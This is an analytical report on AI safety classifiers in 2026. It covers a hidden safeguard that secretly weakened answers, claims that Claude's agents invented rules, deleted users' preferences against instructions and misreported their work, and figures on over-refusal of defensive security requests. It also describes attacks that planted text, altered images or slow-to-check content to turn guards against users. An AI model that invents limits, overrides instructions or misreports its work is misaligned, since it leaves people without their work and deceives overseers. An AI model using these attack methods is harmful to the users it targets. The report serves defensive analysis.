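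The original card estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If the affected organisations were 0.1% of customers and sent an average amount of traffic, about 30% of their requests (0.03 divided by 0.1) would have received weakened answers. The true share was likely lower, because AI developers probably send far more requests than the average customer, but it could still have been a noticeable part of their work. Almost all other customers would never have encountered the safeguard.

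Playtech's *AI-ul Claude ar strica intenționat munca utilizatorilor, dar Anthropic neagă categoric* reports that Edwin Arbus, of Anthropic's communications team, acknowledged that the company had limited answers to some AI research tasks during Fable 5's first two days.

### The argument for hiding a safeguard

Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes the company's explanation for hiding the safeguard. A visible safeguard has to be robust, which takes time, because people can probe it by rewording a request until it gets through. A hidden one is much harder to probe, so Anthropic could aim it more narrowly, launch sooner and flag very few harmless requests.

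*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes the technical case in more detail. Automated searches for jailbreaks try thousands of prompts and keep the ones that the classifier fails to flag. A program can easily record whether a notice appeared, but detecting whether an answer is slightly worse than it should be is much harder.

Events after Anthropic made the safeguard visible give the argument some support. The company told Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, that users might see more false positives. One reader of the LessWrong essay reported that Fable 5 had already switched to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a machine-learning paper. The reader said the work was still good and only the notice had revealed the switch. This is one anecdote, but it suggests that even an expert user may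 not notice a switch to a weaker model.

The essay's main reply is that users cannot report false positives they cannot see. Complaints about visible refusals had helped Anthropic make earlier classifiers more precise, and a hidden safeguard would end that feedback. Nobody outside the company could check its claim of "very few false positives". The company could also widen the safeguard later, and customers would notice, at most, that the model seemed worse.

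Hiding the safeguard also affected people whose requests it might never have flagged, an effect the 0.03% estimate leaves out. Safety researchers known to the essay's author could not tell whether their projects counted as frontier development, so they hesitated to use Fable 5 at all. Nathan Lambert, who works on openly released models, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that he could not trust the best model in the world in his own field.

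It is less clear whether the safeguard would have stopped serious rivals. One commenter on the essay argued that a Chinese laboratory would study the pattern for a few hours and then treat weakened answers as refusals. Another replied that a laboratory that had never seen the model's full-strength answers would have nothing to compare the weakened ones with. The reply is reasonable, but a rival could try the same programming problem with and without any mention of language models and compare the quality of the answers.

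Another question in the essay is why Anthropic did not hide its cybersecurity safeguards, if hiding a safeguard makes it harder to defeat. A possible answer is that secretly weakening a security report could cause harm, because a hospital that trusted the report would leave real flaws unfixed. If so, the same concern applies to a researcher who relies on a weakened answer about an AI system's safety.

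### The objections and the reversal

Some critics objected to the restriction itself. Goldman quotes Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI as saying that Anthropic would keep using its top model for frontier research while hindering everyone else. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolies. Behnam Neyshabur, who had helped lead Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, feared the restriction would slow research on diseases such as cancer when it involved building AI.

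Others accepted the restriction but objected to the secrecy. Mowshowitz, in his review *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, considers it legitimate for Anthropic to keep rivals from using its models to build their own, even if the motive is partly commercial, but he regards hiding the restriction as a serious mistake. Lambert, too, asked why Anthropic had not simply used a classifier that sends these requests to a weaker model, as it did for the other categories.

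Within two days, Anthropic apologised and announced that it would do this. By 11 June it had also revised the system card. In the current version, the old safeguard appears only in the list of changes and in a section on the model's welfare. The exact wording of the original policy survives mainly because its critics copied it.

### The sabotage allegations of November 2026

In late November, developers accused Claude of deliberately spoiling their work. The accusation was more believable because Anthropic had secretly weakened some answers in the June episode.

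Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn’t Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026) describes two of the main complaints. Astropulse, who makes image models for pixel art, compared a model that Claude had helped build with one built using Google's Gemini 4 Neon. The first still drew broken figures after 24,000 training steps, while the second drew clean ones after 4,000. He said Claude had ignored his instructions and built something different from what it described. The difference is large, but one pair of training runs is not enough to tell sabotage from a bad design decision.

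The other complaint, from Jake Kozloski, who runs the dating service Keeper, includes more evidence. According to a timeline drawn from Keeper's logs, the company's machine-learning lead told Claude on 20 October to keep all of members' listed preferences about looks unless doing so hurt accuracy. Claude agreed. Within two hours, one of its helper agents had set aside ethnicity as a "protected trait" and another had done the same with skin tone. Two days later, Claude's own review agent recommended that a human decide, but the agent fixing the code deleted the skin-tone preferences anyway. In November, Claude drafted a message assuring the lead that every preference was included.

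By Keeper's count, about 6.5% of the members who had described the looks they wanted lost those preferences entirely. The rule discarded a whole preference if any part of it mentioned skin tone, so a member who had asked for light skin and blue eyes lost both. It also removed preferences about features the model did not track, such as freckles.

If the logs are accurate, Claude's agents disobeyed a clear instruction and misreported what they had done. This does not establish that Anthropic wanted them to. Kozloski had asked Gemini, a competing model, the leading question of whether Claude had sabotaged the code, and Gemini also summarised the evidence. The removal of freckles looks more like the result of a badly written rule than a political one.

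Arbus denied that Anthropic had trained Claude to sabotage work. According to Playtech, he said that on long tasks the model can become too cautious and keep following rules it has invented, and that Anthropic sees the same problem in its own projects. This fits well with Keeper's timeline, in which one agent introduced a rule, another extended it, and a month later an agent on a different task treated it as established. But the timeline can't rule out a hidden instruction, because it records only what the agents wrote. Only Anthropic's serving records could show whether some intervention had acted on the requests.

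Claude's own statements do not help establish whether it sabotages AI research. Pietro Schirano, an entrepreneur who accuses it of doing so, says that it calls the damage a mistake when he confronts it. Drew Breunig, founder of the company Cmpnd, points out that a chatbot may apologise even for a justified decision.

Anthropic does acknowledge that it trained Fable 5.2 to be worse at some tasks that could speed up AI development, though it maintains that ordinary programming is unaffected. This limit is in the model's weights, so someone who audited only the classifiers would not find it. It also doesn't obviously explain Keeper's case, because the change to Keeper's code lists Opus 5.5 as co-author. *Anthropic Denies Claude Sabotages Work* (Kowalski, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's system card, Mythos 5.2 quit without running an experiment in 63% of research tests. A user whose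 project failed might therefore blame sabotage when the model had stopped early.

The published evidence therefore supports a complaint about unreliable agents much better than a claim of sabotage. None of it shows a classifier altering anyone's answers. Distinguishing a secret restriction from ordinary bad work would take many comparisons on the same tasks.

### The export-control order of June 2026

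The order that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone came on 12 June, three days after the models launched. It restricted who could use them and did not mention classifiers, at least according to Anthropic, the main public source for the episode.

Anthropic examined the Amazon report behind the order and found that every model it tested, including the small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the report's one exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had reached only the classifier's safety margin.

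Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier to block the technique, "working closely with the government". The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The new classifier raised more false alarms, so settling the dispute also inconvenienced programmers around the world.

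While its two most capable models were unavailable, Anthropic had a strong reason to make whatever change would satisfy officials, though it does not claim that they demanded the classifier. In this way, a government can influence what a classifier flags without giving an order about it.

Whether the change reduced any risk is less clear. If weaker models could do the same work and the old safeguards were already strong, blocking the technique seems to have achieved little. But officials may have worried that someone could extend the technique to more dangerous tasks, or had evidence that Anthropic did not publish. An outsider can't decide between these explanations without knowing the government's reasons.

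Anthropic at least told the public what it had changed. It described the blocked behaviour, acknowledged the false positives and promised to notify users whose requests the classifier stopped.

The episode also gave the government a larger role in later releases. Anthropic promised to give officials early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It will also share any new safeguard it creates in response to a serious jailbreak for independent testing. Government testers could catch mistakes that the company misses, but they could also ask for changes before any user had seen the original rules.

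Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The scale rates how much capability a technique adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. The Amazon technique would probably score low on the first measure, since weaker models matched the result. An agreed scale might make it harder for a government to act on an alarming report alone, though the companies drafting this scale would also be judged by it. Anthropic wants strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers.

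### OpenAI's agreement with the Department of War

On 27 February 2026, OpenAI agreed to supply models to the US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, for classified work. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. OpenAI keeps control of its safety systems and expects to verify the department's compliance partly by running and updating classifiers. Engineers and researchers with security clearance will help.

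The contract prohibits less than OpenAI's red lines do. It allows the Department to use the system for "all lawful purposes" and rules out independent control of weapons only where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control. A classifier that enforced OpenAI's red line literally might block a use the contract permits. OpenAI claims full discretion over its safety systems, which suggests it could block such a use, but it does not explain how it and the Department would settle a disagreement.

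A classifier can read the messages military staff send to the model and the model's replies. That should be enough to catch an explicit request to rank citizens by loyalty, but many of the contract's conditions depend on facts outside the conversation.

| Red line | What the contract restricts | What a classifier may be unable to tell |
|---|---|---|
| Mass domestic surveillance | Deliberate tracking or monitoring of US persons, including with purchased data | Whether the people in a file are American, and whether hundreds of small requests belong to one programme |
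| Autonomous weapons | Independent direction of weapons where existing rules require human control | Whether a person will approve the output before a weapon acts on it |
| High-stakes automated decisions | Decisions that the same rules reserve for a person | Whether an official reviews the answer or simply applies it |

The cleared staff could ask about such facts, so they are at least as important as the classifiers. OpenAI also relies on the models running only in the cloud, because it believes fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the weapon itself. This seems right for a drone that has lost its radio link, but it is less convincing for a connected weapon or for software that chooses targets before launch.

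Classified use also removes most outside checks. A military analyst who gets an absurd refusal cannot post it online, as a programmer using Fable 5 can, because the request is classified. Independent researchers can't test the system in use. The public would learn that a classifier had missed a violation, or that someone had quietly loosened it, only if OpenAI, the Department or a whistleblower revealed it.

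On 2 March OpenAI announced changes to the agreement, which now explicitly prohibits intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from commercial sellers. The original ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, but left unclear whether that covered purchased data. The Department also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a separate agreement. OpenAI can now write clearer rules into a classifier's policy, but the classifier gets no more information about where a file came from.

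OpenAI can terminate the contract if the government breaks it, but it would have to detect the violation and be willing to lose the customer and perhaps suffer retaliation. *OpenAI Reaches Classified AI Deployment Deal With DOW* (Smith, 2026) reports that Anthropic rejected the Department's "best and final offer" over similar concerns about surveillance and autonomous weapons. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the war secretary indicated that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. OpenAI opposed the designation and asked the Department to offer the same terms to every AI company. A supplier that has seen this happen to a competitor may hesitate to tighten a classifier against the Department's wishes.

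There is also a case for the Department's side, because control of the classifier gives OpenAI some control over a military tool, and an update that wrongly blocked requests during an operation could put people in danger. Requiring both sides to approve changes in advance would reduce that risk, but it would also let the Department veto changes to the classifier that checks its requests.

### Orders that a company may not disclose

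Some governments have powers that might support a secret order to change a classifier, though none of these three cases involved a known order of that kind. Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets a minister give a telecommunications operator a technical capability notice, which requires the operator to maintain the technical means to carry out surveillance warrants. A judicial commissioner must approve the notice, and the operator must not reveal it without permission.

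The Act defines telecommunications services broadly, so it may cover a chat assistant. A notice is meant to help carry out warrants, so it would more naturally support an order to copy one person's conversations than an order to block a political topic. An inline classifier would be a convenient place to add such a function because it already processes every message.

In February 2025, Apple withdrew its strongest backup encryption from new users in Britain, after press reports that it had received a notice about encrypted backups. Apple could not confirm the notice, but its customers could see that the feature was gone. An AI provider's customers would see no such change if the provider added one account to a list inside its serving pipeline.

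Australia's Assistance and Access Act 2018 applies more clearly to AI companies because it covers anyone who provides an electronic service to users in the country. Technical capability notices under the Act must not create a "systemic weakness", but the Act leaves room for changes aimed at a particular person. Retraining a classifier in a way that affected every user might break that rule. A setting that treated one account differently would be easier to defend in court, and other users would be less likely to notice it.

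### When lawful direction counts as capture

"Capture" and "repurposing" describe who controls a classifier and what they use it for, but not whether that use is acceptable. The disputes of 2026 were about legal authority, disclosure, scope and the chance to appeal.

Legal authority is the easiest justification to establish, but it does the least to show that a redirection is acceptable. Lambert conceded that Anthropic had the right to restrict its own model but still found the hidden safeguard unacceptable. OpenAI gives the law more weight. It argues that AI companies need to work closely with the democratic process, and its contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules in force when it signed, so that later changes in the law would not weaken its protections. But current law also allows governments to make secret demands, and a company that relied on legality alone would have no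 reason to object to them.

Mowshowitz saw disclosure as the main issue, and the June episode shows that there are degrees of it. Anthropic disclosed the hidden safeguard in general terms on page 13 of the system card, so a careful reader could learn that some answers would be worse, but users could not tell which ones. Users need a notice with the answer itself to know when to try another tool or check the work again. Anthropic's argument about probing is a reason to keep a classifier's exact rules secret, but a much weaker reason to let someone build on an answer that the company has deliberately made worse.

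Disclosing a rule doesn't settle its scope. Willison welcomed the visible fallback but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the whole category. The LessWrong essay expresses doubt that anyone can separate frontier development from other AI research, including safety research. With a category this vague, an operator can honestly announce a rule and later apply it to people who had no reason to think it covered them. A narrow rule is easier to check against its stated purpose. The June classifier, for example, targeted a technique that Anthropic could describe and test, though it still affected ordinary debugging.

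In every case, the weakest point was the means of appeal for the people affected. Fable 5's users had no appeal procedure, and they got the hidden safeguard removed because someone read a long document closely and thousands of people complained. During the export controls, Anthropic could negotiate with the government, but the programmers who would get the extra refusals had no part in the talks. Under OpenAI's agreement, the people with the most at stake are those the military might wrongly monitor, and they would have no way to learn that a classifier had failed to protect them.

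A secret notice could satisfy the first test and fail the second and fourth by design. Only the judge reviewing the notice could then speak for the users. The judge would need technical advice from outside the agency requesting the change, because a small adjustment to a threshold or a list can affect many people not named in the warrant.

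## Using false alarms, delays and refusals as weapons

An outsider can use a classifier to harm people without breaking into it or getting anyone to change it. If a template, photograph or web page that someone else supplied contains something the classifier flags, the user loses the service and the operator records the flag against the user's account.

### False alarms planted in someone else's requests

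Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025) gave an early account of this attack in *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword*. They asked whether an attacker could repeatedly make a safeguard block a chosen victim's harmless requests, whereas most earlier research on safeguards had looked at harmful requests that get through.

Their definition treats a request as the user's text u joined to a template t, the fixed text that an app adds. The safeguard f returns 1 for "unsafe" and 0 for "safe". The attacker wants a changed template t′ such that

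f(u + t) = 0 but f(u + t′) = 1

for as many harmless texts u as possible. To change the template, the attacker could exploit a flaw in the victim's app or trick the victim into installing a ready-made template. In another version of the attack, the template stays the same and the attacker changes f by poisoning its training data.

Llama Guard 3 is an open guard model, so an attacker can study its weights. About 30 characters of text planted in a prompt template made it reject over 97% of harmless requests. The text does not have to ask for anything harmful, and someone skimming the template might mistake it for a stray fragment.

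In the poisoning test, 20 training examples made a ChatGPT model refuse 78% of harmless requests. The test measured the main model's own refusals, so it is only indirect evidence about separate classifiers. Zhang and colleagues also tried a backdoor version, in which the model refuses only when the template contains a chosen phrase, so other customers of the same model would notice nothing.

An attacker who can change files on the victim's computer could simply break the app instead. Zhang and colleagues reply that planted text is harder to notice. This is true at first, but a user whose requests all fail will probably try another computer and find that the app works there. The attack makes more sense where flags have lasting consequences. If a provider uses past flags to decide how far to trust an account, a few days of false alarms could hurt the victim long after someone has cleaned up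 the template.

Some defences against jailbreaks might also help here. One looks for oddly worded text, and another scores several slightly altered copies of a request, because a planted string may stop working when a few characters change. An operator could also score the template and the user's text separately, which would at least show whether the problem was in the template or the user's text.

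### Ordinary photographs that guards flag

*The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that does not require access to the victim's computer. The attacker publishes photographs of pets or landscapes, altered so slightly that people see nothing wrong. When a user downloads one and uploads it to an image editor or asks a model about it, the guard that checks the picture and the question together reports a violation.

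Earlier methods failed because the attacker cannot know what the user will ask. Shi and colleagues tested their pictures on four guard models with simulated users who wrote their own questions. The guard models flagged 78 to 84% of the requests.

The attacker can also influence which category the guard reports, such as violence or sexual content. A false flag for sexual content could lead to a suspension where another flag would only block the request.

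The attack requires full access to the guard's weights. Anyone can download the weights of an open guard such as Llama Guard 3 Vision, but large providers keep those of their own classifiers private, and these tests do not show that the pictures would work against them. A company that installs an open guard unchanged is more vulnerable. The attacker also has little control over who downloads a published picture. The method suits the attacker Shi and colleagues imagine, a competitor who wants to annoy a service's customers. They also warn that frustrated users may turn their safety filters off.

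An operator could require a second guard of a different design to agree before a flagged picture counts against an account. An alteration fitted to one guard's weights may not fool the other, though it is more likely to if both guards started from the same base model.

### Guard models that take too long

Some guard models write out an analysis before they give a verdict. Operators use them with agents, programs in which a language model reads files or web pages and then takes actions such as running code. An action's safety can depend on what the user wanted and what the agent has just read, and simple filters are bad at taking this context into account. The agent has to wait for a verdict before it acts.

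Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Shield to Target*, showed that a third party can make this wait much longer. The attacker only has to place text where the agent will read it, such as on a web page or in a code repository, and needs no access to the guard under attack or to the user's instructions. Text developed against one open guard also made eight other models, including versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini, produce 13 to 63 times as many tokens as usual.

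Six older methods of slowing down language models achieved a slowdown of at most 1.2 times. They distract the model with an unrelated task, but a guard mostly inspects such a task instead of performing it. The new text resembles the safety analysis that the guard is supposed to write, so the guard continues it.

Zhou and colleagues then attacked four complete agent systems. The table gives the longest delays they measured, so a typical delay would be shorter.

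| System | What the agents do | Longest delay, compared with normal |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Several agents work together | 148 times |
| BrowserGym | Use websites | 131 times |
| OpenHands | Write and run code | 36.3 times |
| OSWorld | Operate a desktop computer | 18 times |

In the LangGraph test, the agents shared a guard service, so checks unrelated to the poisoned document had to wait behind the slow ones.

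This weakness affects guards that reason at length, including the slow modes that operators may prefer because their output includes the rule behind each flag. Activation probes and small text classifiers do not have it, because they do a fixed amount of work for each token they read.

### How a few slow checks overload a service

If a share s of checks costs c times the normal amount, the total load on the guard, compared with normal, is

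1 + s(c − 1).

Suppose 2% of checks take 50 times the normal amount of work, a multiple within the range that Zhou and colleagues measured. The load is then 1 + 0.02 × 49 = 1.98 times normal. A service already using more than about half its capacity can no longer keep up, and its queue grows for as long as the attack continues. At 13 times the normal work, the same 2% of checks would raise the load by only 24%.

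Users can suffer long delays even if the service still has capacity to spare. Take a guard that handles checks one at a time in order of arrival, needs half a second for each, and is busy 40% of the time. If requests arrive at random, standard queueing theory gives the average wait before a check starts as

W = λ · E[S²] / (2(1 − ρ)),

where λ is the number of arrivals per second, E[S²] is the average of the squared checking times, and ρ is the share of time the guard is busy. Normally W is about 0.17 seconds. With the 2% of slow checks, ρ rises to only 0.79, but W rises to about 25 seconds. The squared term is responsible, because one 25-second check delays everyone who arrives behind it. Real guard services process many requests in parallel, which reduces the effect, but an operator who watches only average load could still miss the problem.

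### Fail-open, fail-closed and the limits of a time limit

The obvious remedy is to stop any check that takes too long. In the example, a limit of five times the normal duration would reduce the load to 1 + 0.02 × 4 = 1.08 and the average wait to about a quarter of a second. This solves the capacity problem but leaves the operator without a verdict on 2% of requests.

A fail-open system lets requests through when the guard runs out of time. An attacker can exploit this by placing text that is slow to check next to a harmful instruction, which the agent then carries out. A fail-closed system blocks those requests instead, so the attacker can stop any agent that reads the poisoned document. Blocking 2% of requests would be 40 times the 0.05% that Anthropic's system flagged in its trial. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a token limit shifts the failure but does not eliminate it.

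Their tests of other remedies were also discouraging. Filters in front of the guard missed the planted text because it reads like ordinary safety analysis. More capable guard models sometimes produced even longer answers because they followed the planted text's structure more closely, so upgrading the guard could make the problem worse.

If an operator's time limit for each check includes time spent in the queue, harmless checks will start to expire during an attack. The service would then let many customers' requests through unchecked if it fails open, or refuse them if it fails closed. Counting only computing time towards the limit avoids this, though people may still have to wait.

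Giving each customer a separate queue limits how far the damage spreads. If all the poisoned checks come from one customer who normally sends 2% of the traffic, that customer's load rises to 50 times normal and everyone else's stays the same. Separate queues don't help the affected customer, and the operator needs more hardware because idle capacity in one queue can't serve another. If the operator pays for the guard by the token, a cap on each account's spending limits the bill, but an attacker can use up the victim's allowance early in the day.

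The operator can choose differently for different actions. When a check runs out of time, the system could let an agent open another web page but not send money or run a program. It could also pass the request to a small classifier that uses a fixed amount of computation. That classifier's verdict would be less reliable, but an attacker could not delay it in this way.

### Malware that tries to provoke a refusal

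Attackers have already tried to exploit refusals. *GuardBreaker*, by the security company ESET, describes a script that UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned hacking group, used against a target in Ukraine. The script installed a program that downloads more malware. It also contained a comment asking for help building a nuclear weapon. Comments have no effect when a script runs, and ESET believes this one was there to make an AI code scanner refuse to read further. According to Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware to trip AI safety* (2026), UAC-0099 usually targets transport and energy companies and has passed victims on to Sandworm, a group linked to Russian military intelligence.

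ESET does not claim that the attempt fooled a scanner. In June, Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026) had already described the same idea and noted that it threatens only systems that rely on a language model for the first look at a file and do not clearly mark the content as untrusted. Conventional scanners that search for known patterns or watch what a program does are unaffected. ESET also mentions a related case, a software package that repeated "You're absolutely right!" tens of thousands of times, apparently to use up the space a model has for reading the file.

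These tricks depend on a scanner that fails open. If the scanner treats a refusal as "nothing found", malware passes by triggering the model's safeguard. ESET recommends that a missing answer trigger further checks and that no model decide on its own that code is safe. This is sound advice, but attackers can exploit the extra checks. ESET expects some to steer AI systems towards steps that require human review, because the wait gives them time.

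### False matches that lead to a report about a person

A user whose request is blocked can usually try again, but a match with a list of illegal pictures can lead to a suspended account and a report to the authorities. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel measured how often this kind of match goes wrong when nobody has tampered with the pictures (*Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, USENIX Security 2026).

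The study covered two perceptual hashes, Microsoft's PhotoDNA and Apple's NeuralHash. Hundreds of technology companies use PhotoDNA. Apple designed NeuralHash to scan photographs stored in iCloud. It dropped that plan after criticism, but the software is still on Apple devices for a purpose the company has not disclosed.

NeuralHash reduces a picture to 96 bits. If the bits were random and independent, someone would have to hash about 2⁴⁸ pictures, or 280 trillion, before two different ones were likely to share a hash, which is called a collision. Among 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces, the first collision appeared after about 70,000. The full set produced 12 collisions, and 270 when the researchers heavily blurred the photographs. A set of the same size without people produced none. Faces apparently resemble one another in ways that make many of the bits predictable.

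PhotoDNA matches hashes that are close to each other, and Microsoft does not publish the threshold for how close they must be. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel tried two values from a range that earlier researchers had recommended.

| Measure | Stricter threshold (150) | Looser threshold (175) |
|---|---|---|
| False matches among the celebrity photographs | 1 | 32 |
| Near-identical pictures missed | 24.1% | 17.8% |
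| Estimated share of pictures with a false match, in a set of 1 million | 0.005% | 0.16% |
| The same, in a set of 100 million | 0.51% | 16.1% |

The estimates count pictures that match any other picture in the same set, but a real service compares uploads with a list. The researchers' model can be adapted to that case. PhotoDNA's 1,152 bits behave for faces like an ideal hash of only n′ bits, where n′ is 34.2 at the stricter threshold and 29.2 at the looser one. The chance that a harmless face matches something on a list of L faces is then roughly

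L / 2^n′.

With a million entries, about 1 in 20,000 photographs of faces would produce a false match at the stricter threshold, and about 1 in 600 at the looser one. A service that checked a million such photographs a day would get about 50 or 1,600 false matches a day, respectively.

The European Commission has cited a false positive rate for PhotoDNA of at most 1 in 50 billion. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel conclude that the real rate is many orders of magnitude higher. The source of the older figure did not explain what it counts. If it counts comparisons between two pictures, it is fairly close to the result for the celebrity photographs, which form about 20 billion pairs, only one of which matched at the stricter threshold. But the original design requirement was about wrongly classifying a picture, and one picture checked against a million entries has a million chances to match. The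 error rate per picture is therefore higher than the rate per comparison, and it is the one that matters to the person who uploaded the picture.

Real error rates could be lower, because most of the photographs show celebrities from the front and the researchers had no access to illegal material. But the companies have not disputed the measurements. Apple reproduced all the NeuralHash results and is looking for solutions. The researchers confirmed that their PhotoDNA results apply to the version now in use.

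Apple's plan would have provided some protection by waiting for about 30 matches and then having a person review them. By the NeuralHash estimates, someone with 10,000 photographs of faces would get about six false matches against a list of a million. Reaching 30 would be extremely unlikely if the matches were independent, but they may not be. Parents often take dozens of similar photographs of the same child, and if one matches by mistake, others may too.

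An attacker could use the same weakness to incriminate someone. Earlier researchers showed that a harmless picture can be altered to force a match in NeuralHash, and the attacker could send such a picture to the victim. The attacker would need to know a hash on the list. An unaltered picture that happens to match a listed hash would work even better, because an investigator would find no sign of tampering, but it would be harder to obtain.

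A person can quickly recognize either kind of false match by looking at the picture, so human review before any report is the most important protection. However, it lets a stranger see someone's private photographs. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel also point out that reviews and appeals can take a long time, during which the user may be locked out of the account and its data.

### Refusals as signals of software vulnerabilities

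A refusal may also reveal something about the material the model was examining. In October 2026 the security company CrowdStrike described a method it calls Guardrail-Based Vulnerability Discovery. In the summary of *When AI Guardrails Expose Vulnerabilities*, the company claims that safeguards meant to keep models from helping attackers "can signify issues that defenders can interpret and act on." If a safeguard reacts while a model is examining a program, the model may have found something an attacker could use.

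The idea is plausible, but nobody outside CrowdStrike appears to have tested it, and the company sells security products. CrowdStrike also does not claim that most reactions point to real flaws, and other evidence suggests that many would not. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) analysed 2,390 exchanges from a competition in which students defend computer systems against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate, but models refused 12.2% of them. They refused 22.7% of requests for vulnerability assessment and 43.8% of requests for help making systems more secure. Refusals were 2.72 times as likely when a request contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", even if the user had explained that the work was defensive.

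A refusal may therefore depend more on how the question is worded than on whether the code is flawed. If one file in 100 had a serious flaw, and safeguards reacted to half of the flawed files and 22.7% of the others, only about 2% of the reactions would be to flawed files. Some classifiers are even less informative. For example, Fable 5's cybersecurity classifier may block a search for vulnerabilities whether or not the code has any.

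An attacker could learn more from a block by noting when it happens. A block before the model starts work can depend only on the request and the code submitted with it, while a block halfway through an answer may mean that the model had begun to describe a working attack. Even then, it helps to know whether a classifier or the model itself stopped the work, because models can also refuse on their own. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview sometimes resisted legitimate security research, although it lacked the additional safeguards of publicly available models.

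A fair test would compare how safeguards react to programs with known flaws before and after repair, using the same wording every time. If they reacted much more often to the flawed versions, defenders could use the reactions to decide which files to inspect first. A company could do this with a public model, without special permission to see the details of an exploit.

Attackers could do the same with any program whose code is public. They would learn only that a file was worth examining and would have to find the flaw themselves, perhaps with another model. With Anthropic's models, they could also see from the category returned with a refusal whether the cybersecurity classifier had triggered it.

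## Verdicts and logs as a source of intelligence

A user who gets a refusal learns one verdict and perhaps its category, while the provider holds every user's verdicts alongside their accounts.

### What a flag leaves behind

A record of a flag would normally hold the text of the exchange, the account, the time, the category, the score and the action taken. OpenAI tells developers that its abuse-monitoring logs may contain prompts, answers and classifier outputs. Human review adds to this record. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), reviewers consider the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time, so their notes may cover much more than the flagged message and may include a judgement about the user's intentions that appears nowhere in the chat.

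A store of flagged requests reveals much more than a random sample of the same size. For a sensitive topic T, the concentration is

P(T | flag) / P(T) = P(flag | T) / P(flag).

Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, and 1,000 of them come from people describing their own suicidal thoughts. A classifier that flags 80% of those requests and 0.01% of all others would flag about 1,800 requests, including 800 from these people. A random sample of 1,800 requests would contain an average of 0.18 from them, so their requests are about 4,400 times as concentrated in the store of flagged requests.

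The formula implies that the greater accuracy users want also makes a classifier's records more useful to a thief. In this example, halving the false alarms would raise the share of flags that are actually on the topic from 44% to 62%.

With category labels, a thief doesn't have to read through raw chats to sort them. A short database query can return every account flagged for self-harm, or every biology flag from one company's staff. With SingGuard's political category, the same kind of query could list people who had insulted officials, along with anyone the guard had flagged by mistake.

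### How long providers keep the records

The retention periods below come from Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, its developer page *API and data retention*, and OpenAI's developer documentation. "Covered Models" is Anthropic's name for its most capable tier, currently the Fable and Mythos models from version 5 to 5.2. Under zero data retention, which business customers must apply for, the provider normally discards prompts and answers after replying.

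| Service | Ordinary conversations | Flagged conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, consumer plans | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Text up to 2 years, scores up to 7 years |
| Claude Covered Models, business customers | 30 days | Text up to 2 years, scores up to 7 years |
| Other Claude models, zero retention | No storage after the answer | Text up to 2 years |
| OpenAI programming interface, default | Up to 30 days in abuse-monitoring logs | Longer if the law requires it or OpenAI needs it to prevent harm |
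| OpenAI programming interface, zero retention | No content in those logs | Images that may show child sexual abuse; other content in special cases |

For Claude, a classifier score can be kept five years longer than the text it was based on. Someone wrongly flagged for violent extremism could then still have the flag on record after the text that would disprove it has been deleted.

"Zero retention" also means different things at Anthropic and OpenAI. Under its agreements, Anthropic can keep any text that an automated system flags. If its systems flagged 0.05% of requests, the rate in the trial of its newer classifier, Anthropic could keep about 50 of a law firm's 100,000 exchanges for up to two years. It also keeps the safety classifier's results. OpenAI can keep and read a zero-retention customer's flagged text only after moving the customer to a stricter regime for certain models, a change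 it must announce to the customer in writing.

According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, some businesses are exempt from the 30-day retention rule and can use the Fable models internally with zero retention. This exemption lasts until a new storage system is ready. Where the rule does apply, the cloud company holds the records of customers who reach Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's Agent Platform, so an intruder may have more than one place to look.

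Deleting a record may not remove everything derived from it. A version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* lets the company train models for its trust and safety team on flagged conversations, and a model can retain traces of its training data.

### Three routes to the records

An intruder may need very little skill. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had left a database open to the internet without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including plain-text chats and secret keys. DeepSeek closed it after Wiz reported it. Wiz's researchers were looking for weaknesses, and no theft is known. The entries were general logs rather than a store of flags. A hacking group would have an extra reason to want flags, which would show whether safety staff had noticed its accounts. It could also target customers' gateways, such as those running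 the compromised LiteLLM software, which may store copies of the same requests.

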